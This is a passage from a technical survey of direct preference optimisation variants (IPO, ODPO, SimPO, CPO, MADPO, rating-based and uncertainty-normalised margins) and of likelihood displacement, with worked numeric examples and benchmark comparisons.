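Ordinary DPO has k = 1. With k = 0, the reference model drops out, and a pair is ranked correctly once its loss falls below 0.693. The pair A over C would start with a loss of 2.127, so its initial gradient would be much stronger. Across nine values of k from 0 to 2, ranking accuracy and win rate moved together when k was at least 1.25. They diverged in models whose weights had moved far from the reference.

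Chen and colleagues suspect that training for larger margins far from the reference model damages the writing ability acquired in pretraining. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one small model and one dataset.

### On-policy data as a remedy

Chen and colleagues suggest that on-policy data, which compares responses sampled from the model being trained, could reduce the mismatch. Many iterative methods also update the reference model between rounds. If the trained model in the example became the new reference, c for A over C would fall from 20 to 11 and the gradient weight would return to 0.5. The pair would be easier to correct, but the model would no longer be anchored to the original reference.

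Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, compared on-policy responses with the fixed responses in UltraFeedback. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled both kinds of data. They trained three models for two rounds with every combination of the two, and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B (SFT) | Phi-2 |
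|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Fixed | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Fixed, then fixed | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Fixed, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy, then fixed | 36.4% | about 22% | 5.7% |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5% | about 19% | 5.6% |

On-policy data was clearly better for Llama 3, which had already had extensive instruction training. Zephyr did better with fixed data in the first round and gained 12.5 points from on-policy data in the second. Two rounds of on-policy data left Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, slightly below its starting score.

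Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of alignment. A model first needs diverse responses to learn what the preferences are, and later needs high-quality responses to refine its behaviour. A weak model's own samples are neither diverse nor high-quality. This explanation is partly circular, because they define the stages by which kind of data works better. For practical use, they also propose estimating the stage by testing whether the fixed data or the model's own output is closer to the preferred distribution of text.

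These experiments suggest starting a weak model on fixed data and moving to on-policy data once its responses are good enough to learn from. But they measured win rates, not ranking accuracy, so they do not show that on-policy training corrects the ranking of more pairs.

### Does DPO match RLHF only under a condition?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, a paper at the ICML conference, draw a stronger conclusion from the reference model's errors. They claim that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective if and only if every pair in the data satisfies

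c < (r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) / β

where r is the true reward. If the reference model favours a dispreferred response too strongly, they argue, the two methods optimise fundamentally different objectives.

The derivation of DPO does not support this claim. Under Bradley–Terry, the reward difference equals log(α / (1 − α)), so the inequality holds exactly when the ideal optimum ranks the pair correctly. The inequality does not determine whether DPO and RLHF share that optimum.

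To see this, suppose the data contains both labels in their true proportions. For a margin m, the expected DPO loss is

−α · log σ(m) − (1 − α) · log σ(−m)

Its derivative is σ(m) − α, which is zero when σ(m) = α. The best margin is therefore log(α / (1 − α)), the true reward difference, whatever the value of c. If the comparisons cover every response and the model can represent the solution, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum. With 80% agreement that A is better than C, both end up favouring C by 6.1. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that RLHF also misranks such pairs.

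The error is in their proof that the methods differ when the condition fails. The proof starts from the RLHF optimum, raises the log-ratio of the misranked pair slightly, and shows that the DPO loss falls. But it includes only the loss on the label that favours y_w. In the example, raising the log-ratio by 2 reduces that loss from 0.223 to 0.186, but when the 20% of annotators who prefer C are included, the expected loss rises from 0.500 to 0.503.

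The same argument would apply to pairs that satisfy the condition, since raising the margin always reduces the loss on a single label. The other half of the proof, which shows that the methods agree when the condition holds, uses the true label frequencies, so the two halves rest on different assumptions about the data.

Yang and colleagues' concern is more relevant to datasets with a single recorded label per pair. If DPO treats that label as certain, the best margin is infinite, while RLHF with the true reward still has a finite optimum. This difference arises for every value of c, but it comes more from comparing one label with the true reward than from the two methods, because a reward model fitted without restriction to the same label would diverge too. DPO's infinite optimum would also put the pair in the right order, so real DPO models misrank pairs because training stops well before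 that optimum.

The methods can also differ when the model cannot represent the shared optimum. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The model has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities in proportion to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. If it makes the first response more likely than the third, the second becomes the least likely, even though it has the highest reward.

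With 50 comparisons between the first and third responses and five for each of the other pairs, DPO gave the three responses probabilities of 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, ranking the second response last although it was the best. With ten comparisons per pair, the probabilities were 0.21, 0.48 and 0.31, and the second response ranked first. DPO's ranking therefore depends on how many comparisons each pair has, whereas RLHF with the true rewards would always favour the second response. If the reference model gave all three responses equal probabilities, every pair would satisfy Yang and colleagues' condition. The condition is therefore not sufficient for real models either.

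### Negative targets and constrained preference optimisation

Yang and colleagues also interpret DPO as a soft version of a hinge loss. If one divides the DPO loss by β and lets β grow without limit, the result is

max(0, −c − log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_θ(y_l|x)))

This loss is zero once the model's log-ratio reaches −c. For A over C the target is −20, so the loss would be zero even with C still e^20 times as likely as A. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO's target log-ratio can be negative.

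But training also starts at −20. In this limit the loss is zero before the first step, so the model would learn nothing. At β = 0.1, the DPO loss at −20 is 0.693 and the gradient weight is 0.5, so training continues past the supposed target.

They describe models as trapped when the log-ratio is above its starting value but still negative, as it is for all three pairs in the example. The gradient never reaches zero there, so training slows but doesn't stop, though the slowdown can be severe. In their data, the reference model's log-ratios have a standard deviation of about 47. For a pair with c = 47, the weight falls below 0.01 by the time the order changes.

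Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a reward for ranking the dataset's pairs correctly to the RLHF objective. After an approximation, this leads to the loss

L = −log σ( margin − γ · (1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

where γ controls the strength of the addition. The subtracted term means that a pair needs a larger margin to reach the same loss.

The formula cannot work as written with whole-response probabilities. In the example, 1/π_ref for A is e^120, or about 10^52. With γ = 0.25, the value used in the main experiments, the target margin would be about 3 × 10^51. Every pair would keep a gradient weight of 1, as in the unweighted baseline that produced repetitive summaries in the original DPO experiments. Yang and colleagues presumably used probabilities on a different scale, such as per-token averages.

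Their ranking analysis replaces the subtracted term with a constant, 2γ. At γ = 0.25 and β = 0.1, this raises the optimal log-ratio by 5. For A over C with 80% agreement, the optimum would move from −6.1 to −1.1, so C would still be more likely. They also derive a variant whose extra margin grows with c and guarantees the right order at the optimum, but they have not tested it. This guarantee has the drawback seen in the VPN example, because it would require the model to assign a higher probability to a specific long paragraph than to "You're welcome."

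CPO nevertheless did well in tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. SimPO, another baseline, uses average log-probabilities and no reference model:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | IFEval, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.1% | 28.9% | 34.0% |
| SimPO | 25.9% | 30.0% | 33.8% |
| CPO | 26.6% | 32.6% | 35.1% |

The clearest result is CPO's lead over DPO on Arena-Hard, where the 90% confidence intervals do not overlap. CPO's lead over SimPO on that benchmark is within the intervals. The differences on AlpacaEval 2 are small. They may also slightly favour CPO, because γ = 0.25 was the best of seven values on that same benchmark.

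Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of the training pairs violate their condition. The average reward term, already divided by β, is only 0.20. If this came from a Bradley–Terry reward, annotators would have agreed only 50.5% of the time, so the reward model's scores are probably on a different scale. Because the reward term is so small, the 45.5% is roughly how often the reference model favours the dispreferred response. If annotators agreed 80% of the time on every pair and the log-ratios were roughly normal, about a third of pairs would still violate the condition, so the ideal optimum would still often misrank pairs.

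In another experiment, they deliberately weakened the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained DPO and CPO on the remaining pairs. With GPT-4.1 as judge, DPO's length-controlled win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, and CPO's were 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. CPO also moved more training pairs out of the region between the starting log-ratio and zero. CPO's lead was large, but its win rates were still below the 34.0% it scored from the original reference model under the same judge. Without a matching DPO score, it is unclear which method lost more.

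In a final comparison, Yang and colleagues removed the negative targets from ordinary DPO by setting every negative reference log-ratio to zero. This version scored 23.9%, against 34.0% for CPO. They take this as evidence that CPO's margin does more than prevent negative targets. The gap also suggests that much of CPO's advantage comes from something else, perhaps from requiring larger margins on all pairs, including those the reference model already ranks correctly.

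## How large should a margin be? Fixed, offset and adaptive targets

Constrained preference optimisation adds an extra margin to every pair, which raises the question of how far apart two scores should be. Plain DPO sets no limit when each pair has only one label. Its gradient weight falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.12 at 2 and 0.007 at 5, but never reaches zero, so the best margin is infinite. If a pair has several labels and some disagree, the best margin is finite. With 80% agreement, for example, it is log 4 (about 1.39). But a handful of labels can all agree by chance, which makes the best margin infinite again.

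As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains, Azar and colleagues, who proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in 2023, argued that DPO is prone to this because it removes the separate reward model, an important source of regularisation in RLHF. In practice, a separate reward model gives finite rewards, so the KL penalty can limit how far the language model moves to increase its reward.

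### IPO: a finite target

IPO replaces the reward with a win rate. It looks for the model π that maximises

average of P(y preferred to y') over y from π and y' from μ − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where μ is a fixed distribution of opponents and τ plays the role of β. The solution has the same form as before, with the win rate in place of the reward. The difference between two responses' log-probability ratios is therefore the difference in their win rates divided by τ. A Bradley–Terry reward grows without limit as a preference becomes certain, but a win rate cannot exceed 1, so the gap stays finite.

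For one pair, the IPO loss is

L = ( log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2τ) )²

With τ = β, this loss is zero at a margin of exactly 0.5. The number comes from the win rates. If A always beats B and the opponent is equally likely to be either of them, A wins 75% of the time and B 25%, counting a response against itself as half a win. With mixed labels, the best IPO margin is the share of annotators who prefer y_w, minus one half:

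| Annotators who prefer y_w | Best DPO margin | Best IPO margin |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.45 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.50 |

The margins in the example list are 0.3 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C and 0.9 for A over C. IPO would widen the first and narrow the other two, but it cannot bring all three to its target of 0.5 because the margin of A over C is the sum of the other two. The best compromise is 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, which are the differences in win rate when the opponent is equally likely to be A, B or C.

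An IPO margin can still be read as a reward, but only as a win rate against particular opponents. Suppose A and B both always beat C, and A beats B 80% of the time. A's win rate is 0.3 higher than B's against an even mixture of A and B, but their win rates are equal against C alone. The opponents in *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) are the reference model's responses. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) keeps the sampling distribution separate from the reference model, which shows how each affects the optimum.

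A finite target also makes it easy to tell when IPO will leave a pair in the wrong order. As Chen and colleagues point out, the target for the trained model's log-ratio is the reference model's log-ratio plus 1/(2τ), which is 5 at τ = 0.1. The three pairs in the example start with log-ratios of −8, −12 and −20, so a model with zero IPO loss on any of them would still rank it wrongly. Correcting A over C would require τ below 0.025.

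IPO avoided DPO's overfitting in a small synthetic bandit experiment described in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). However, *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO, like DPO, controls only the gap between two responses, not how far each one's probability moves from the reference.

### ODPO: an offset that grows with the quality gap

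IPO has the same target for a narrow preference as for an overwhelming one. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, used ratings to distinguish them. Their loss, ODPO, subtracts an offset from the margin:

L = −log σ(margin − Δ), with Δ = α · f(score of y_w − score of y_l)

The scores come from human ratings or a classifier, f is an increasing function, and α sets the strength. Like the lambda weights in LiPO, the offset uses graded labels, but it shifts the margin at which the gradient fades instead of multiplying the loss. The derivation uses the fact that adding Gumbel noise to each reward and picking the higher total produces Bradley–Terry choices. The probability that y_w's total is higher by more than Δ is then σ(margin − Δ).

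Even with an offset, the margin has no finite optimum. With Δ = 2, the weight falls from 0.5 at a margin of 2 to 0.007 at a margin of 7, but it never reaches zero, so training on a single label keeps increasing the margin. The margin is also no longer the log-odds of a preference, because its size depends on the rating scale, f and α. It can be read as a reward only loosely, because training has stretched it for pairs with large rated gaps.

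In their main experiments, Amini and colleagues set Δ to the logarithm of the score gap. For a gap of g, this makes the initial gradient weight g / (1 + g), which is 0.09 for a gap of 0.1, 0.5 for a gap of 1 and 0.75 for a gap of 3. The offset is negative for gaps below 1, so one effect of ODPO is to reduce the weight of near-ties. In their task of writing positive film reviews, two reviews that the classifier labels the same way differ in score by at most 0.5 and get an initial weight of at most 0.33, while a positive and a negative review differ by at least 1.

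These experiments used small models. ODPO generally achieved more positive sentiment than DPO at a given divergence from the reference model, most clearly with the fewest training pairs. When the task was to reduce toxicity, ODPO nearly halved it with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO barely changed it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO came closer to ODPO's result. For summaries by a 6-billion-parameter model, Amini and colleagues based the offsets on human ratings from 1 to 7. ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of its comparisons with DPO at five sampling temperatures. With 100 prompts per temperature, only the 62% is clearly above chance.

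### SimPO: a fixed offset on the average token

SimPO, one of the baselines for constrained preference optimisation, uses the same offset γ for every pair and changes the score itself. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, dropped the reference model and averaged the log-probability over the |y| tokens of each response:

L = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ )

Suppose A has 80 tokens and C has 60. Their trained log-probabilities of −116 and −105 become −1.45 and −1.75 per token, so A scores higher even though its total is lower. With β = 2 the margin is 0.6, and with γ = 1 the weight is σ(0.4), or 0.60. The weight falls to 0.5 when the per-token gap reaches γ/β = 0.5, where the geometric mean probability of A's tokens is 1.65 times that of C's.

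Training continues to widen the gap past γ, as in ODPO, even though Meng and colleagues call γ a target margin. The margin also doesn't measure a preference in the way DPO's does. If 80% of annotators prefer A and every label carries an offset of 1, the best margin is 2.15 instead of 1.39, and DPO would give 2.15 only if 90% preferred A. Without a reference model, a high SimPO score may simply mean that the text was predictable to begin with. The score is useful for training, but it is not the implicit reward that DPO derives from the RLHF objective.

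On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rates show how much each change mattered for two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models:

| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% |

Length normalisation accounts for 9.6 and 13.0 points, and the offset for only 4.7 and 1.2. Without normalisation, the models wrote long, repetitive text. Raising γ kept improving reward accuracy on held-out pairs, but the win rate rose and then fell, so a larger margin is not always better. IPO, one of the baselines, scored 3.3 to 6.5 points below DPO in all four of the paper's setups, even after careful tuning.

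### Rating gaps as a second reward

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, return to offsets based on ratings and give them a different derivation. Their first method, RDPO, adds the rating to the reward in the RLHF objective, with a coefficient of β/β_1. The usual steps then lead to

L = −log σ( margin − (β/β_1) · rating gap )

This is ODPO without f. If the labels follow Bradley–Terry, the best margin is the log-odds of the preference plus the scaled rating gap. With 80% agreement, a rating gap of 2 and β = β_1, it is 1.39 + 2 = 3.39. Subtracting the scaled rating gap recovers the ordinary reward. A pair with a single label still has no finite best margin, because its log-odds are infinite.

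Adding the two rewards may count the same preference twice. If the ratings equalled the annotators' true rewards, RDPO with β and β_1 both at 0.1, as in the main experiments, would be the same as RLHF with β at 0.05. Most of the compared methods, apparently including DPO, used β = 0.1, so a weaker KL penalty could explain some of RDPO's advantage.

The second method, ML-RDPO, does produce a finite target. It treats the rating gap as a noisy measurement of the reward gap, with variance V:

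L = −log σ(margin) + (rating gap − margin)² / (2V)

At V = 0.01, the tuned value, the optimal margin for a pair with a rating gap of 2 is 2.001. The ratings dominate, and the margin is a reward on the rating scale. Because the two terms are separate, ML-RDPO can also learn from pairs without ratings. It did better than DPO even when only half the pairs had ratings.

The theoretical argument for ratings is that preference labels reveal little about the size of a large reward gap. The worse response is preferred in about one label in 150 at a gap of 5, and about one in 400 at a gap of 6. Distinguishing these gaps takes hundreds of labels but could take only one accurate rating. Accordingly, the known error bounds for methods that use only labels grow exponentially with the largest possible reward, while Viano and colleagues prove a bound for ML-RDPO that grows only polynomially with the reward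 and the rating variance. These are upper bounds on error under idealised assumptions, so they do not predict how much faster a real training run will be.

For RDPO, they prove that the error is governed by the smaller of the ratings' error and ordinary DPO's error. Bad ratings should then do no harm, but only if β_1 has the right value, which depends on both errors, and a developer knows neither. In experiments, they swapped the two responses' ratings in 10% or 30% of the pairs and trained Llama-3.1-8B. Performance fell quickly at β_1 = 1/40, which relies heavily on the ratings, but hardly changed at β_1 = 1/10. Adding random noise to the ratings gave a similar result.

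With intact UltraFeedback ratings, RDPO had the highest win rate against GPT-4 in three of six combinations of model and benchmark, and came second or third in the rest. ML-RDPO was less consistent, though it came first on AlpacaEval for two of the three models. The tests used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge.

### Margin Adaptive DPO: a different weight for every pair

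Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, takes the opposite approach to ODPO and strengthens the pairs with small gaps. The method, MADPO, first trains a separate reward model and measures each pair's reward gap h. A coefficient c then determines how far to stretch or shrink that gap. It is greater than 1 below a chosen threshold and less than 1 above it. MADPO multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by

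w = σ(c · h) / σ(h)

If each label occurs in its Bradley–Terry proportion, the weighted labels have the same effect as a true gap of c · h, so the best margin is also c · h. With c = 3, a gap of 0.5 gives a target of 1.5. The margin is then a deliberately distorted reward that exaggerates small preferences.

Rho states that the same target applies to pairs above the threshold, but this conflicts with a safeguard in the method. When a label contradicts a large reward gap, w would become enormous, so MADPO resets it to 1. The rare contrary labels then have too little weight to bring the margin down to the target. For a gap of 8, a threshold of 7 and c = 0.5, the target is 4 but the optimum is 7.98. Even c = 0 would only lower the optimum to 7.31. The safeguard does protect against gradient spikes. When Rho reversed the labels of 30% of the pairs, all with large reward gaps, gradients stayed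 close to those of DPO, while a version without the safeguard had spikes orders of magnitude larger.

Rho tested MADPO by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. A language model judged 1,000 summaries twice, with the order swapped, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. MADPO's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 31 to 35 percentage points against DPO and 65 to 68 against IPO, depending on the sampling temperature. It led β-DPO, a 2024 method that adjusts β for each batch, by 2 to 11 points.

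Nearly all of the gain came from stretching small gaps. DPO's net win rate against the untrained model was 42% to 45%. A version of MADPO that only shrank large gaps reached 48% to 52%, and one that only stretched small gaps reached 80% to 83%. The weak effect of shrinking is to be expected if the safeguard mostly cancels it.

Stretching small gaps may help for a reason other than the larger target, since MADPO's weight also filters out labels that contradict the reward model. With c = 3, a pair gets a weight of 1.13 if the reward model scores the preferred response 2 higher than the other. If it scores the preferred response 2 lower, the weight is 0.02 and the pair has almost no effect on training. The ablation doesn't separate this filtering from the effect of stretching. With one label per pair, the weight also doesn't make that pair's optimum finite. The model reaches the intended target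 only by generalising across many similar pairs.

### Dividing the margin by uncertainty

A gap of a given size means less on a prompt where annotators' judgements are erratic. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, a paper from September 2026, combine an offset based on how strongly annotators preferred a response with a scale q for each prompt. They compare two ways of doing it:

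score for the first = margin/q − offset

score for the second = (margin − offset)/q

Both use the loss −log σ(score). For A over C, with a margin of 0.9, an offset of 0.5 and q = 2, the first score is 0.9/2 − 0.5 = −0.05 and the second is (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2. In the first, a noisy prompt needs a larger margin to get a positive score (1.0 instead of 0.5). In the second, the required margin stays at 0.5, and q only controls how sharply the loss responds when the margin falls short.

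To estimate q, they split the prompts into five groups and trained five auxiliary models, each on four of the groups. Each pair then got its margin from the model that was not trained on its prompt. They trained a small network to predict q from the prompt, within limits of 0.5 and 2, by comparing these margins with the strength labels. In another variant of the second method, they divided each response's log-probability ratio by the response's length but kept the reference model, which SimPO drops.

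They trained Llama models on HelpSteer3, a dataset with human strength ratings, and had a reward model compare their outputs with those of DPO on 800 prompts. A win rate of 50% would mean no difference from DPO:

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Strength offset only | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| ODPO | 51.4% | 52.8% |
| SimPO | 51.2% | 58.9% |
| Offset and scale, second form | 55.9% | 55.8% |
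| Same, with length normalisation | 61.5% | 65.3% |
| β-DPO | 24.5% | 8.7% |

Neither the offset alone nor ODPO helps much here. The full method is well ahead, partly because of the learned scale. With q fixed at 1, the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate was lower, at 56.6%. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as judge, the length-controlled win rates were 21.6% for the full method, 17.8% with q fixed, 16.4% for DPO and 15.3% for SimPO. However, each model comes from a single training run, and Khorasani and colleagues did not retune every baseline. Their method also needs five extra models, while the baselines got no extra computation.

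They acknowledge that it is doubtful whether q measures uncertainty. A single comparison cannot separate a reward gap from the noise around it. Verdicts from two annotators on the same pair could, if the annotators gave different preference strengths, because the two scores would differ by the known difference in offsets divided by q. But most prompts in the dataset have only one pair. They also prove that length alone can distort the estimate. If two prompts have the same strength labels and the same average gap per token, but response lengths vary more on one of them, that prompt gets the larger q without length normalisation, even though its annotators were no less certain.

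### Training on large gaps or small ones

These methods differ in which pairs they emphasise. ODPO gives less weight to pairs with small gaps and MADPO gives them more, yet the papers on both report improvements over DPO. Another approach is to choose which pairs to train on. In their experiments with instruction-tuned models, Meng and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt and kept only the best and the worst according to a reward model. If the scores were normally distributed, the average gap would be 2.3 standard deviations, about twice that between two random responses. β-DPO instead filters each batch during training, favouring pairs whose current implicit reward gap is close to a chosen value, so it tends to drop both the easiest pairs and those the model gets badly wrong.

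Part of the disagreement is about what "gap" means. ODPO and MADPO measure it with an external score that stays fixed during training. β-DPO uses the implicit reward, which changes as the model learns, so a pair can be hard early in training and easy later, even though people's opinion of the two responses has not changed.

The rest comes from a trade-off between how reliable a label is and how much information it gives. Under Bradley–Terry, a label on a pair with a reward gap of 0.5 is right only 62% of the time, against 95% for a gap of 3. Pairs with large gaps are safer when labels are noisy and nothing else can check them, but a label that was almost certain in advance gives little information. Measured by Fisher information, one label on the pair with the smaller gap gives about five times as much information about the size of its gap. This makes small gaps more useful when many labels,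 or a good reward model, can average out the errors. MADPO has such a reward model, which may be why it can emphasise small gaps.

This explanation fits the results, but none of these experiments varies the gap and the label noise separately. Tuning may matter just as much. β-DPO was the strongest baseline in Rho's tests, but it won less than 9% of its comparisons with DPO on Khorasani and colleagues' larger model. Its responses there were more than twice as long. Rho tuned β-DPO for the task, whereas Khorasani and colleagues took their baseline settings from earlier work. Rho also notes that β-DPO's formula can make β negative on a difficult batch, which would train the model to favour the dispreferred responses.

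### Strength of preference and ease of telling texts apart

A Bradley–Terry margin measures how reliably annotators tell two responses apart, not how much the difference matters, even when it is estimated perfectly. If two answers differ only by a spelling mistake and 99% of annotators prefer the clean version, the margin is 4.6. If one of two medical answers recommends a dangerous dose, and only 60% of annotators notice and choose the safe one, the margin is 0.41. Doubling both the reward gap and the noise would leave the labels, and therefore the margin, unchanged.

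Asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response measures preference strength directly, but indirect signals are cheaper to collect. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) trains reward models using response times, because people often decide faster when a preference is strong. Since some annotators are faster than others, it ranks comparisons by speed only within a group, such as one annotator's answers. A Plackett–Luce loss then treats each comparison as an item whose score is its reward gap, and adds an item with a score of zero at the bottom of the ranking. The loss therefore pushes every gap above zero and favours larger gaps for faster decisions.

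On synthetic data with simulated response times, this method needed only 61% to 83% of the data to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The advantage disappeared when the times were shuffled, so it depended on the timing information. But grouping by annotator corrects only for differences between people. A fast answer may still reflect an easy comparison instead of a strong preference. For example, an obvious spelling mistake is quick to spot. Kaufmann and colleagues also used agreement between annotators as a signal, but it has the same weakness, as the medical example shows.

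The implicit reward also distorts the margin, because it depends on how many tokens differ. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1.39 requires a relative change of 13.9 in log-probability. If the two responses are 100 tokens each and share no text, training can spread this change over 200 tokens, about 0.07 each. If they differ only in one token of the dose, everything before that token cancels out of the margin. Unless the probability of the later text also changes, training must then multiply the odds of the right dose token over the wrong one by about a million. A filter that selects pairs by their implicit margin could therefore treat a dangerous error as a trivial difference.

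## When the margin grows and the preferred response becomes less likely

Lowering all three trained log-probabilities in the example list by 10 changes neither the DPO losses nor the Plackett–Luce loss. But A goes from being e^4 (about 55) times as likely as under the reference model to e^−6 (about 1/400) times as likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement, which they define as the average log-probability of the preferred responses falling during training while the loss also falls.

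As whole sequences, these responses lose only a minute amount of probability to other text, but the effect on individual tokens is larger. If A has 80 tokens and its log-probability falls by 6, the average fall is 0.075 per token. This makes a typical token about 7% less likely, and the probability it loses goes to other tokens at the same position. These shifts can noticeably change the text the model writes.

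Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, explain that the DPO loss allows this because it gives one equation for two unknowns. In their example, the reference probabilities are 0.02 for the preferred response and 0.01 for the other, β is 1, and the target preference is 10 to 1. The loss is at its minimum whenever the preferred response is 20 times as likely as the other. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, and both are higher than before. So do 0.001 and 0.00005, and both are lower. (The paper prints the last figure as 0.0002, which would make the ratio 5.)

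### Overlapping gradients

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain the direction by looking at a single training step. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A DPO step moves the model's parameters along g_w − g_l, so to a first approximation

change in log π_θ(y_w|x) = C · (g_w·g_w − g_w·g_l)

change in log π_θ(y_l|x) = C · (g_w·g_l − g_l·g_l)

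where C is the learning rate times β times the weight σ(−margin). The inner product g_w·g_l is large when the same parameter changes would raise both responses. Each log-probability therefore depends on the other's gradient, which Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement.

Suppose g_w·g_w is 4 and g_l·g_l is 9. If the inner product g_w·g_l is 2, the preferred response gains 2C and the dispreferred response loses 7C, as intended. If the inner product is 5, the preferred response loses C and the dispreferred response loses 4C. The gap still grows by 3C, so the loss falls. If the inner product stays at 5 but the two squared lengths are swapped, both responses gain, which is a problem when the dispreferred response is something dangerous that the model should stop writing. Yuan and colleagues find that the dispreferred gradient is often the longer one, which makes both responses more likely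 to lose probability.

Shared tokens are one source of overlap. The responses "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" and "Negative sentiment based on my judgement" are identical after the first word, so training pushes the same words up after "Positive" and down after "Negative", two very similar contexts. The size of the push on a token's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) is 1 minus the token's probability. If the model gives a shared word a 90% chance after "Positive" and 70% after "Negative", the upward push is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.3. Where the two contexts share parameters, the net push is downward. The proof assumes that the model is more confident about the shared words after the preferred first word.

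Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small on sentiment labels. The log-probability of the preferred response rose when each response was a single word. It fell when the responses shared a short ending, and fell further when they shared a long one.

### Pushing down unlikely text

Training against a dispreferred response can also make the preferred one less likely when the two share no words. Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the last. Its logit falls by 0.99 times the step size, and each of the other logits rises in proportion to that token's current probability. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are 80.3%, 13.9%, 5.6% and 0.2%. The most likely token gains about ten percentage points, mostly from the two middle tokens, because the last had only one to lose. If the preferred response uses one of those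 middle tokens, it becomes less likely.

Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes it to the negative gradients in the DPO loss and reports that the effect lowers the log-probabilities of both responses and makes models more repetitive. DPO avoids the effect at the first token where the two responses differ, because the upward push on the preferred token cancels the changes to all the other logits. After that token, the contexts differ, so the changes may not cancel.

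Weighting each pair by σ(−margin) should limit the damage, since it reduces the push on a response that already scores far below the preferred one. According to *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies vision-language models, this reduction is often too small for these easy negatives.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts another explanation, under which a fall is inevitable. This explanation assumes that the preferred responses are a representative sample of what the reference model writes. The average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over them is then −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which cannot be positive, so any change to their probabilities lowers the average. The assumption roughly holds if developers have just fine-tuned the reference model on the preferred responses. It does not hold if the preferred responses are the better response from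 each sampled pair, so a fall is not always inevitable.

### From "No" to "Yes"

Razin and colleagues found displacement even with one prompt and one-token responses, where neither shared endings nor conflicts between examples can be the cause. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. This table shows how far the preferred token's probability fell at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts:

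| Model | Trained preference | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | another form of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
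| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

A shift from "Yes" to "yes" is harmless, but one from "No" to "Yes" reverses the answer, which Razin and colleagues call catastrophic. In these examples, catastrophic shifts occur when the preferred and dispreferred tokens have similar meanings.

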